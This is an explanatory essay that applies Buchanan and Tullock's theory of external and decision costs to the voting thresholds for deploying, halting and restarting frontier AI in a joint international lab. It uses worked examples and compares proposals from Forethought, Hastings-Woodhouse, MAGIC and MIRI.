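# Decision costs and external costs in voting to deploy or halt frontier AI

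## How do external costs and decision costs determine a voting threshold?

External costs are the losses that a member of a voting group expects from group decisions it opposes. Decision costs are the losses it expects from bargaining and from waiting while the members look for agreement. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, uses these two costs to explain how a rational person would choose a voting threshold, the number or share of votes a group needs before it may act. Raising the threshold reduces external costs but increases decision costs, so the best threshold is the one that minimizes their sum.

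Buchanan and Tullock were thinking of towns and national governments, but their reasoning also applies to a joint AI lab, which several governments would own and oversee together to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). Its members would have to vote on deploying a model, meaning putting it to use inside or outside the lab, or releasing its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run it. They would also have to vote on halting, which means stopping training or use already under way. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary.

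### The two cost functions

The theory considers one kind of decision from the viewpoint of a single member. The member counts as a cost whatever it expects to lose through other people's actions, so the cost is zero when nobody else's conduct hurts it. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a man who wears red underwear. His choice harms nobody else, so a group has nothing to decide. They meant the method to work for any activity, "from tooth-brushing to nuclear disarmament".

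In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they write external costs as

$$C_i = f(N_a)$$

where $C_i$ is what member $i$ expects to lose through the actions of others, with future losses discounted to their present value, and $N_a$ is the number of members, out of a total of $N$, who must agree before the group acts. The more members who must agree, the fewer decisions will go against any one of them, so the curve slopes downward.

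The lowest threshold is the any-person rule, under which any single member can order the group to act. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that pays for its roads out of a general property tax and repairs any street a resident asks it to. Each resident gets a better street and pays only a small share of the bill, so everybody asks and the town spends far too much on roads. They expect this rule to leave members worse off than no collective action at all, because property law limits what neighbours may do to each other much more strictly than what a government may do to them. If a joint AI lab used this rule for deployment, one government could release a model in the name of all the others.

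The any-person rule differs from dictatorship because unwelcome orders can come from anyone, not just from one known person. The average taxpayer would therefore do better with a single road commissioner than in a town where anyone may order road repairs.

At the right end stands unanimity, where external costs fall to zero. Buchanan and Tullock explain why in the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, with the case of an oil field that many owners drill at once. An owner with newer equipment than the rest will welcome some joint limit on drilling, since the free-for-all hurts everyone. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may well set them to suit older equipment. As long as an owner can end up in the minority, it must expect some loss, and only a veto of its own removes that expectation. (Whether a member who uses a veto harms the others is a separate dispute.)

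Decision costs, $D_i = f(N_a)$, rise with the number of members who must agree, while external costs fall. (Buchanan and Tullock write $f$ in both formulas, though the two functions differ.) They count only the cost of reaching agreement with others, not the effort of making up one's own mind. That cost is modest at low thresholds, because the rest can replace a member who asks too much. It climbs steeply near unanimity, where every vote is indispensable and each member can hold out for better terms. They also count the worthwhile bargains that members fail to strike. They concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

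### Where the total is lowest

Buchanan and Tullock find the best rule by adding the two curves and finding where the sum is lowest. If that is at $K$ members, the group should act when $K$ of its $N$ members agree.

The table adds external costs and decision costs for a group of nine members with one vote each, where $k$ is the number of votes the group needs in order to act. All the numbers are illustrative, and decision costs are the same for both kinds of business.

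| Votes needed ($k$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision costs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 17 | 30 | 60 |
| External costs, ordinary business | 64 | 49 | 36 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, ordinary business | 64 | 50 | 38 | 29 | 23 | **20** | 21 | 31 | 60 |
| External costs, severe losses | 100 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 83 | 74 | 50 | 0 |
| Total, severe losses | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 91 | 80 | **60** |

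For ordinary business, the total cost is lowest when six votes are required. Raising the threshold from five votes to six reduces a member's external costs by 7 and adds 4 in decision costs, so the total falls by 3. Raising it from six to seven reduces external costs by 5 and adds 6 in decision costs, so the total rises by 1.

A group can also lower its external-cost curve by requiring its decisions to treat all members alike. An outvoted member then has less to fear, and Buchanan and Tullock expect such a group to settle for a lower threshold. A joint lab that had to offer every deployed model to all members on the same terms would reduce at least the losses that come from unequal access.

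### Severe losses, ordinary business, and staying out

A group should therefore use different voting rules for different kinds of decisions, and Buchanan and Tullock draw separate diagrams for two broad classes.

One diagram covers decisions that alter property or personal rights the community has already settled. External costs stay high under almost every rule and drop sharply only when the rule requires near-unanimity. Decision costs may matter little, because a member who might lose that much will accept a great deal of bargaining to have a veto or something close to one. Their practical example is zoning. Some towns let 20 per cent of nearby owners block a change in the permitted use of a plot, so four-fifths must in effect consent. The table's rows for severe losses are modelled on this diagram, and their total cost keeps falling as the threshold rises to nine votes.

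The other diagram covers ordinary government activities, such as schooling, policing, fire safety and mosquito control. A member expects to lose some of these votes without being ruined by any of them. External costs fall steadily as the threshold rises, and the sum of external and decision costs is lowest somewhere in the middle.

A government that fears grave and lasting harm from deploying a model will draw the external-cost curve for severe losses, while one that expects a modest commercial setback will draw the ordinary curve. Deploying and halting are different activities, each with its own external-cost and decision-cost curves, so the theory doesn't require them to have the same threshold. Buchanan and Tullock define a constitution by its use of more than one decision rule, though they allow that a group may save something by applying the same rule widely.

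In a further diagram, Buchanan and Tullock compare joint action with leaving an activity in private hands, marking the cost of the private option as a fixed height on the vertical axis. Joint action is worthwhile only in the range of thresholds where the total cost curve falls below that height. Below that range, a member expects too much harm from the others' decisions, and above it, bargaining uses up the gain from acting together.

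The private alternative to a joint AI lab is for each government, or the companies on its soil, to carry on alone. If going alone costs a member 30 in the table's illustrative units, the lab is worth joining for ordinary business at any threshold from four votes to seven, but not at three or eight, where membership costs 38 and 31. When losses are severe and going alone costs 70, only unanimity makes the lab worth joining. If going alone costs 55, no threshold does. The choice of threshold therefore also affects whether governments have reason to form the lab.

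### Why 51 per cent has no special standing

Buchanan and Tullock derive their voting threshold without mentioning simple majority, the rule most people associate with democracy. Unanimity stands out because external costs fall to zero there. Nothing comparable happens at one half, and they see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49. The midpoint would be special only if one of the cost curves had a sharp kink there, and they put the burden of proof on whoever claims it does.

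Dennis Mueller, another public choice economist, later drew decision costs with such a kink, as Nguyen notes in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2024). One reason to expect a kink is that, with a threshold below one half, two separate groups can each have enough votes to give opposite orders. In a nine-member lab with a threshold of four, four members could deploy a model and four others could withdraw it the next day. This is an argument against thresholds below one half, but it doesn't show that 51 per cent is better than 60 or 75.

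Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In his model random proposals come before a group, each bringing every member a gain or a loss. Members vote for whatever benefits them, with no bargaining and no standing alliances. Write $E^+$ for the average gain of a member who gains and $E^-$ for the average loss of a member who loses. A proposal with $n^+$ winners among $n$ members raises the group's expected welfare when $n^+E^+$ exceeds $(n-n^+)E^-$. The best rule passes exactly those proposals, so the share of votes in favour has to exceed

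$$\alpha_0 = \frac{E^-}{E^+ + E^-}$$

When gains and losses are of equal size, the best threshold is one half. When losses are three times as large as gains, it is three-quarters, or seven votes in a group of nine. In the same group, the best rule is unanimity if losses are more than eight times as large as gains, and letting any single member act if gains are more than eight times as large as losses. Under the wrong threshold, the proposals that pass can leave members poorer in expectation. Malyshev finds this with 21 voters, simple majority rule and proposals that are moderately unfavourable on average, and calls it a "pit of losses".

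Malyshev shows that a group should sometimes lower its threshold when its prospects get worse. For one family of distributions, the ratio of typical loss to typical gain falls when the average outlook gets slightly worse, and this calls for a lower threshold.

Malyshev's model also challenges a claim in *The Calculus of Consent*. Buchanan and Tullock hold that every rational person would want unanimity if there were no decision costs. Malyshev's voters have no decision costs, yet unanimity suits them only when losses are much larger than gains. The results differ because Buchanan and Tullock let the winners pay a loser for its consent, so a good proposal can pass however many voters hold a veto. Malyshev's voters cannot pay each other, so a veto that spares the loser also denies the winners their gains. If no payment could make up for the harm that a government fears from an AI model, Malyshev's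 assumptions fit a joint lab better.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's side

Buchanan and Tullock assume that members choose the rule before they know which side of later votes they will be on. Each member expects to win some votes and lose others, and so looks for the rule that serves an average member best. Buchanan and Tullock compare these members to players who settle the rules of a game before anyone has seen the cards. They also assume that members choose the rule unanimously, since otherwise the group would need a rule for choosing the rule, then another for choosing that one, without end.

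A member would push for a rule that favours itself only if it could foresee which issues will come up and how they would turn out under the generally best rule, and if it expected to gain more from bending the rule on those issues than it would lose on all the rest. It would then have to get everyone else to agree. Foresight is easier in a joint AI lab than in a town, because everybody knows that votes on deploying and halting will come, and a government with a large AI industry probably has a fair idea how it will vote on many of them. The need for everyone's agreement still protects the other members, provided they can walk away without losing too much.

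The theory also assumes a group without permanent coalitions. Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis has little relevance if a lasting, predictable bloc has a clear advantage when the rules are written. Members of such a bloc who considered only their economic interest would never agree to give everyone else an equal say. Buchanan and Tullock add that differences of wealth or class don't undermine the analysis as long as people can move between groups and alliances keep changing.

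Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows how far a joint lab might depart from this. The note, from a research organisation, sketches a project in which several governments build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so, in the note's words, "For most decisions, the US can decide what happens." On those decisions the American vote is enough by itself, and the other members together cannot pass anything. This is Buchanan and Tullock's dictatorship, in which everyone except the ruler expects external costs.

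Forethought asks for two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members for major decisions, including deployment. The other members hold only 48 per cent of the votes between them, so they can stop the United States from deploying but cannot deploy without its agreement. The assumption of shared uncertainty therefore fails completely for routine decisions and about halfway for major ones. The smaller members still don't know which of them will side with the United States on a given vote, so the reasoning still works among them. But the lab no longer has a single best threshold that every member could endorse under the same uncertainty. The United States and the rest would have different cost curves, and they would have to bargain over the threshold in the treaty.

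### When the lowest point lies at an edge, or in two places

Whether total costs have a single low point between the extremes also depends on the shapes of the curves. If both are convex, meaning that each extra vote required lowers external costs by less than the one before and raises decision costs by more, their sum has a single minimum. That minimum lies between the extremes only if the first extra votes lower external costs by more than they raise decision costs, and the last ones do the opposite. If even the last vote lowers external costs by more than it raises decision costs, unanimity is best. Nguyen, an independent scholar writing in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, is therefore wrong to treat convexity alone as enough to put the best threshold between the extremes. He is right that Buchanan and Tullock generally assumed convexity, but the external cost curve in their own diagram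 for severe losses is concave, since it barely falls until near-unanimity and then plunges.

Decision costs may be concave too. Nguyen argues that the first few members are hard to persuade, while later ones come more easily once they see how many have already agreed. If both curves are concave, so is their sum, and its lowest point must be at one end, either the any-person rule or unanimity. Suppose, for illustration, that the decision costs of the nine-member group are 0, 30, 50, 65, 77, 87, 94, 98 and 100. When these are added to the external costs of severe losses in the table, the total is 100 under both the any-person rule and unanimity, and it peaks at 170 at six votes. Six votes was the best rule for ordinary business, but it is the worst rule here.

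When several thresholds tie, Nguyen says, members cannot choose between them on cost alone and need another standard or a second round of bargaining. His mathematics for concave curves is standard and sound, but his cases are hypothetical, and he offers no data on how often real groups have such curves. He also treats a threshold of zero as private choice, whereas in Buchanan and Tullock's original theory the left end of the curve is the any-person rule, which they consider much worse than private choice. His main real-world example of unanimity, voting inside ruling Communist parties, is weak because he describes members who faced heavy penalties for dissent.

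A bloc of voters who always vote together can produce two good thresholds, even with ordinary cost curves. *On Optimal Group Claims at Voting in a Stochastic Environment* (Malyshev and Chebotarev, 2017) modelled 100 voters, some of whom formed a bloc that supported any proposal that raised its members' average gain. Proposals were slightly unfavourable on average. As the threshold rose, the independent voters' expected gain peaked where they had just enough votes to pass a proposal alone. It reached a second, lower peak where a proposal needed both their votes and the bloc's. The average gain over all voters also had two peaks. The bloc did well at the thresholds in between. Under simple majority, a bloc with 52 of 100 votes is in this middle range, because it can pass a proposal alone and the other 48 voters cannot.

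## What voting thresholds have been proposed for a joint AI lab?

Forethought's plan for a joint AI lab requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members for major decisions such as deployment. Its list of major decisions doesn't include halting, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could probably stop training or use by itself. Under some other proposals, a single person can order a halt. Others have no voting rule, and stopping depends on evidence of safety.

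The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Its author describes the note setting out the plan as "more like work-in-progress" than Forethought's usual publications and expects many of the details to be wrong. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, the author also reports having become "more hesitant" about whether such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The plan is still worth working through because it includes enough numbers to check who could pass or block a decision.

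### Votes needed to deploy

The lab would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't train frontier models without the lab's permission and don't attack its members. The lab would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

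A two-thirds majority of the nine founders is six votes, so any four founders could block a deployment. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would own just 7.5 per cent of the equity. Six votes was also the best threshold for ordinary business in the nine-member example.

The other condition, two-thirds of the votes, is harder to meet if governments hold all the equity. The United States and all eight other founders would then have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If every other voter were opposed, the deployment would fail if even one founder with an average share changed sides. With only five of the eight, enough to meet the founders' condition, the United States would have about 61.4 per cent and would need another 5.3 points from outside the founding group, so the two conditions give bargaining power to different sets of governments.

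This changes if companies buy much of the equity, because their shares carry no votes. The table shows how each holder's percentage of the votes depends on who owns the 23 per cent that is for sale.

| Holder | Governments hold all the equity | Companies buy the whole 23% | Companies buy the 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing has no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.0 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
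| Other eight founders | 15.0 | 19.5 | 22.4 |
| Countries in good standing | 10.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Other buyers | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is needed because Forethought doesn't settle whether the 10 per cent carries votes. That share goes to countries that need not be members, but only countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment can have seats on the governing board.

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It could also do so when the lab opened, before any of this equity was sold, if unsold shares carry no votes. Other governments would have to buy more than 1 percentage point to bring the United States below two-thirds, or more than 11 if the 10 per cent has no votes. The 48 per cent that the United States doesn't own is therefore a reliable veto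 only if governments hold enough of it. The founders' condition avoids this weakness, because the United States would need the support of five other founders whoever bought the shares.

That condition is missing from the draft treaty in the note's appendix, where major decisions need only two-thirds of the vote share. This may be an oversight, since the main text states the condition twice. But under the draft as it stands, with companies holding the 23 per cent, the United States could deploy a model or release its weights without any other vote. It could also amend the treaty, because amendments also count as major decisions.

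A technical safeguard might partly make up for the omission. The lab would, if feasible, encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders so that decrypting them would take at least two-thirds of the founders. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of holders can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing. Six governments would then have to cooperate before anyone could run an encrypted model, whatever the vote. The encryption gives much less protection once the weights are decrypted and the model is running.

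It is also unclear whether "deployment" covers use inside the lab. If it covers only release to outsiders, a simple majority could put a new model to work on AI research without the other founders' consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a separate vote on internal use. It concerns a project run by the US government alone, so the voters are technical experts on a board rather than governments. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the start of the main training run, the move to later training, the first internal use, and any expansion of the model's access to systems, data or computing power. The paper gives no figure for the supermajority.

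At each checkpoint, the technical staff would also have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. If they couldn't make one, the project would go no further. Under the Intelsat-style plan, by contrast, governments may vote for a deployment for any reason.

### The original Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules that the plan draws on. Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes. A cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without US support.

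For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over some of the Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch, but they couldn't block it permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

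Launching a satellite was perhaps Intelsat's closest equivalent to deploying a model, and the voting threshold for a launch fell over time. The AI plan has no clause that lowers its threshold this way, so four founders could block a deployment indefinitely.

American influence over Intelsat also declined. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 per cent. The United States had accepted later renegotiation in exchange for a quick agreement and early control. The draft treaty for the AI lab is also interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. Smaller members may find the prospect of later terms less reassuring than Intelsat's members did, since some of the most dangerous deployments could come in the interim period, when the American share is largest.

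### Who could order a halt

Neither version of Forethought's list of major decisions includes halting, and a simple majority decides anything not on the list. This suggests that the United States could stop a training run on its own, while the other members could not do so even together.

This is only an inference, and the plan can be read in other ways. Both lists are open-ended. The longer list includes enforcement of the lab's agreements, which might cover stopping a member or contractor that broke the rules. Withdrawing a model from use might also count as a decision about deployment.

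The draft treaty also requires a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules under which developers must take stronger precautions as models become more capable. Members would adopt the policy by a supermajority of the votes. It could require the lab to stop at specified signs of danger, and smaller members could secure some of these halts in advance by refusing to approve a policy without them. They would have much less power over unforeseen dangers.

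The plan deliberately gives the United States control of routine decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the research behind the plan, argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions, and that leaving the rest to the United States would make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. Yet the plan's author thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be "hugely valuable". Under the voting rules, the other members could get a pause only if the United States agreed to it or an earlier agreement required it.

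The other founders might be able to halt the lab without a vote. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doesn't specify whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, any of the nine could stop some, and perhaps all, of the lab's work, even though eight of them together would lose a vote to halt it.

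The switches are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the lab has built AGI, not to stop unsafe training. The plan has no rule for a founder that uses one because it thinks a training run is dangerous. A switch that any member can use also creates risks, such as false alarms and sabotage.

Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Under the milder alternative, each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy that share if it believed others were breaking the agreement, but the lab could continue working on the remaining chips. Destroying chips is also a poor way to pause, because nobody can switch them back on.

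Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would do so through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty so that it couldn't manipulate that colleague. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Precedents include Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it over a safety or quality problem.

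The US President could also order an immediate halt, for example because of a diplomatic crisis that the staff knew nothing about. A joint lab has no single president, so its members would have to decide which governments, if any, should have this power. They could still copy the rule that one person can order a short halt but a longer one needs more senior approval.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, contains a similar division. The treaty would restrict AI development everywhere instead of creating a joint lab. Under Article III, the head of a new international agency could immediately change the limits on training runs, computing clusters and research if waiting would create a security risk. The changes would need the approval of the agency's Executive Council to last more than 30 days.

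### What it takes to restart

Some proposals make restarting depend on evidence. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international lab that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The lab would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and move on slowly if it could prove them safe. If it couldn't, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs before starting again. The proposal has no voting rule for any of these steps and doesn't specify who would judge the proof. *Taking control* (2023), another text on MAGIC, gives that judgement to world leaders and AI experts.

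Other plans for international development concentrate on which institutions to create:

- The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* raises the possibility of allowing very high-risk AI only inside an international joint lab, with a separate council to make key political decisions.
- *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that a group of "bridge powers" pool some of their early training work to reach the frontier.
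- The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* calls for international institutions to oversee AI, followed by work on transformative AI under human control, but gives no voting thresholds.

The next table compares the rules for deploying, halting and restarting. "Not specified" means that the proposal has no explicit rule for that decision.

| Proposal | Deploying | Halting | Restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
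| Forethought, main text | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Not specified; simple majority by inference | Not specified; simple majority for training by inference |
| Forethought, draft treaty | Two-thirds of votes | Not specified; simple majority by inference | Not specified; simple majority for training by inference |
| Hastings-Woodhouse (US project) | Safety case and board supermajority | Any technical staff member, or the President | Safety case to the board; supermajority suggested |
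| Hausenloy and colleagues | Voting rule not specified; safety checks before release | Voting rule not specified; stop if safety is unproven | Voting rule not specified; wait for new evidence |
| *Article III* (restrictions, no joint lab) | Not specified | Agency head can change limits alone for 30 days | Emergency changes lapse unless the council approves them |

In the US project, restarting is much harder than halting. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority to resume training after a pause because the decision is consequential and possibly irreversible. A minority of a divided board could therefore keep a model switched off. Such pauses could be long, since Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025. This is in some tension with the rule that longer pauses need more senior approval. The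 paper doesn't explain what would happen if the board neither approved an extension nor reached a supermajority to resume, although the requirement for a safety case suggests that training would stay off.

The MIRI treaty has the opposite default for emergency measures. The agency head's changes to the treaty's limits end after 30 days unless the council votes to keep them. The council would have 15 members with one vote each and a quorum of ten. It would try for 24 hours to reach consensus before deciding by a majority of those present and voting. If only ten members attended and all voted, six votes would keep the changes, while a five-five split would end them and leave the treaty's ordinary limits in place.

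*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI proposal, describes a council that would begin with only the United States and China. With two members, any threshold above one half requires both to agree. The agreement would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computing, so under such a threshold either government could keep the prohibition in force by refusing to relax it. The council could admit more members, but the proposal favours requiring the consent of only a few for changes, so that the agreement stays flexible.

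Forethought's plan has no rule for restarting after a halt. If halting needs only a simple majority, resuming training presumably does too, and the United States could end a pause as easily as it began one. Putting a withdrawn model back into use looks more like a new deployment, which would need two-thirds of the votes and, under the plan's main text, six founders. Six founders would also have to help unlock the weights if the lab had locked them again during the halt, which the plan doesn't require.

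## How does a higher threshold protect members who oppose a deployment?

A higher threshold protects opponents because a deployment needs more members' support to go ahead. Suppose a lab has nine members, each with a 70 per cent chance of favouring a sound proposal. With a threshold of five votes, about 27 per cent of members on average oppose the proposal when it passes. With seven votes the figure is 16.5 per cent, and under unanimity it is zero. The protection is less reliable when the same members lose every vote, and people outside the lab may get none.

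### What an outvoted member can lose

Suppose a government votes against releasing a model's weights and loses. Criminals or a hostile state could then use the model to attack that country's hospitals or help build a weapon. The model could also cause accidents, for example by damaging computer systems it was supposed to maintain. Even if it works as intended, another member may adapt it for military use first, or it may replace services that the outvoted country exports.

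Some of these losses end if the lab reverses its decision. The lab can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has released the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no later vote will get all the copies back. This greatly affects external costs, because Buchanan and Tullock count the present value of all expected future losses. Suppose a member loses 2 units a month from a deployment and discounts future losses by 1 per cent a month. If the lab withdraws the model after six months, the present value of the loss is about 12 units. If the loss continues forever at the same rate, its present value is 200 units. If the loss shrinks by 5 per cent a month, perhaps because defences improve, its present value is about 33 units.

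An outvoted member may also have no claim to damages. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a person bears an external cost when other people's actions reduce his net worth and he can neither prevent them nor claim compensation. *The Rule of Unanimity* points out that a minority under majority voting is in this position. An outvoted government in a joint AI lab would be too, unless the treaty gave it a right to payment.

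Releasing the weights of a powerful model could cause the kind of severe loss for which Buchanan and Tullock expect members to want a veto or something close to one. A minor update to a model that members already use is closer to ordinary business. A single threshold for every deployment would be too low for releasing the weights or too high for the minor update.

In Buchanan and Tullock's zoning example, the owners of nearby property have the power to object because they have the most to lose. A lab could likewise give a veto to the members most exposed to a particular deployment, although the members would first have to agree on which of them were most exposed.

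### How many members still oppose a deployment when it passes

The nine-member example can show how much protection each extra vote required to pass a proposal adds. Suppose the lab votes every month on a sound proposal until it passes, and each member favours it with probability 0.7, independently of the other members and of earlier months. These numbers are illustrative.

With a threshold of seven, the proposal passes when seven, eight or nine members favour it. When exactly seven favour it, there are 36 possible pairs of opponents. Each pair has a probability of $0.7^7 \times 0.3^2$, or about 0.74 per cent, so exactly seven members are in favour in 26.7 per cent of votes. The same method gives 15.6 per cent for eight supporters and 4.0 per cent for nine, so the proposal passes in 46.3 per cent of votes.

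Failed votes don't count, because they deploy nothing. Among the votes that pass, 58 per cent have two opponents, 34 per cent have one and 9 per cent have none (the figures are rounded). The average is 1.49 opponents out of nine, or 16.5 per cent. For any threshold $k$, the share opposed is

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{j=k}^{9}\left(1-\frac{j}{9}\right)\binom{9}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,9-j}}{\sum_{j=k}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,9-j}}$$

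where $j$ is the number of supporters. The denominator is the chance that a vote passes, and the numerator weights each passing result by the share of members opposed.

The table also covers unsound proposals, which each member favours with a probability of only 0.3. A threshold protects members mainly by stopping these proposals from passing.

| Votes needed ($k$) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
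| Share of members opposed when a sound proposal passes | 26.8% | 22.7% | 16.5% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Chance that an unsound proposal passes within 12 monthly votes | 71.3% | 26.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Since all members are alike in this example, the share opposed is also the chance that any given member is on the losing side. Multiplying this chance by the member's loss gives the member's external cost. If a member loses 100 units when outvoted, the external cost is 26.8 units with a threshold of five and 16.5 with a threshold of seven.

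For sound proposals, each extra vote required adds more protection than the one before. Raising the threshold from five votes to six reduces the share opposed by about 4 percentage points, while raising it from eight to nine reduces it by almost 9. A simple majority adds little protection, because even the any-person rule would leave only 30 per cent opposed. For unsound proposals, most of the protection comes at lower thresholds. A threshold of seven already blocks 95 per cent of them for a year, so unanimity adds little.

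### Does every extra vote add protection?

In *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules* (2004), the political scientist Keith Dougherty and the mathematician Julian Edward question how closely external costs depend on the threshold. They measure external costs by the expected number of losers when a vote produces a result that fails the Pareto criterion, which accepts a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. On that measure, external costs are negligible under a range of supermajority rules, so unanimity has no clear advantage over them. For some populations, external costs rise with the threshold.

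In the nine-member example, a supermajority gives opponents most of the protection of unanimity if the lab votes once and drops any proposal that fails. A vote on a sound proposal then overrides an average of 2.2 members with a threshold of five, 0.7 with seven, 0.2 with eight and none with nine. If the lab keeps voting until the proposal passes, requiring the ninth vote matters much more, because opponents who block the proposal one month can lose the next. Limiting how often supporters may bring back a failed deployment would therefore also protect opponents, even if the threshold stayed the same.

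Dougherty and Edward (2011), in *The Calculus of Consent and Constitutional Design*, argue that several of Buchanan and Tullock's concepts may be less closely linked than the two believed. For example, scholars often treat unanimity rule and the Pareto criterion as interchangeable. The chapter *Clarifying Concepts* notes that Buchanan called unanimity rule the "political counterpart" of the criterion.

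Unanimity rule is a way of voting, however, while the Pareto criterion is a test of the outcome, and the two can give different results when voters misjudge what is good for them. Unanimity protects each member from being overruled, but all nine governments might still approve a model because its tests missed a dangerous ability, and all nine might then suffer. Buchanan and Tullock would count no external cost, since every member consented.

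### When the same members keep losing

The calculation also assumes that each member's position does not depend on the other members' positions or on how it voted last time. Governments are unlikely to behave this way. A country with no large AI companies may oppose most releases for the same reasons each time, and so may its neighbours.

Suppose that three of the nine members oppose every deployment and the other six support every one. With a threshold of six, the three lose every vote. The average share opposed is a third, but the same three governments bear all the losses. With a threshold of seven, they can block every deployment. A lasting minority of $m$ members can block deployments only if the threshold $k$ is greater than $9-m$, so two such members would need a threshold of eight, and one would need unanimity. A smaller increase in the threshold would not protect them.

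*The value of formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2015) reworks Buchanan and Tullock's theory for voters who belong to one or more groups, so their interests can differ starkly. This is closer to a joint AI lab than a group of interchangeable members is. A government that expects to be in a small, lasting minority should look at how many reliable allies it has, because the average external cost for the whole lab is a poor guide to its own.

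Unequal votes also give members unequal protection. If one of the nine has 52 per cent of the votes, as the United States would under Forethought's plan, it decides every simple-majority vote alone. If members decide independently of one another whether to support a deployment, each of the other eight then opposes 30 per cent of the sound deployments that pass, compared with 26.8 per cent when all nine have equal votes.

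A two-thirds threshold helps small members only if enough of them act together. If governments held all the equity in Forethought's lab, even the eight smaller founders together would need more than 18 percentage points from other governments to block a deployment by vote share. The separate condition for founders protects them much better.

### Paying opponents instead of giving them a veto

A lab could also leave the threshold alone and compensate outvoted members. Buchanan and Tullock treat unanimity and compensation as the same test, if compensation means whatever payment wins a member's agreement. Their example is a factory whose smoke dirties nearby homes. Leaving aside the cost of organising it, they argue that a scheme that taxes the homeowners and subsidises equipment to clean the smoke can win everyone's consent if the smoke does real damage.

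The homeowners pay in this example because the factory is already free to produce smoke. In a joint lab, the threshold would determine who has to pay. Under unanimity, supporters of a deployment would have to pay an opponent for its vote. Under simple majority, opponents might have to pay the majority not to deploy.

Buchanan and Tullock also mention charges for using a public service and taxes matched to the benefits each person receives. They call such devices "substitutes for more inclusive rules". A joint lab could charge members for using a model and put the money into a fund for those the model harms. The fund should pay for demonstrated losses, since paying members for a "no" vote would encourage them to oppose deployments they wanted.

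In the nine-member example, compensation can substitute for a higher threshold. With a threshold of five, compensating an outvoted member for 38 per cent of its losses would leave it with the same expected loss as a threshold of seven and no compensation. To match a threshold of eight, compensation would have to cover about two-thirds of its losses.

If the winners pay into the fund, though, an average member will put in about as much as it gets back over many votes. The fund would still spread large losses among the members and discourage deployments whose supporters gain less than everyone else loses.

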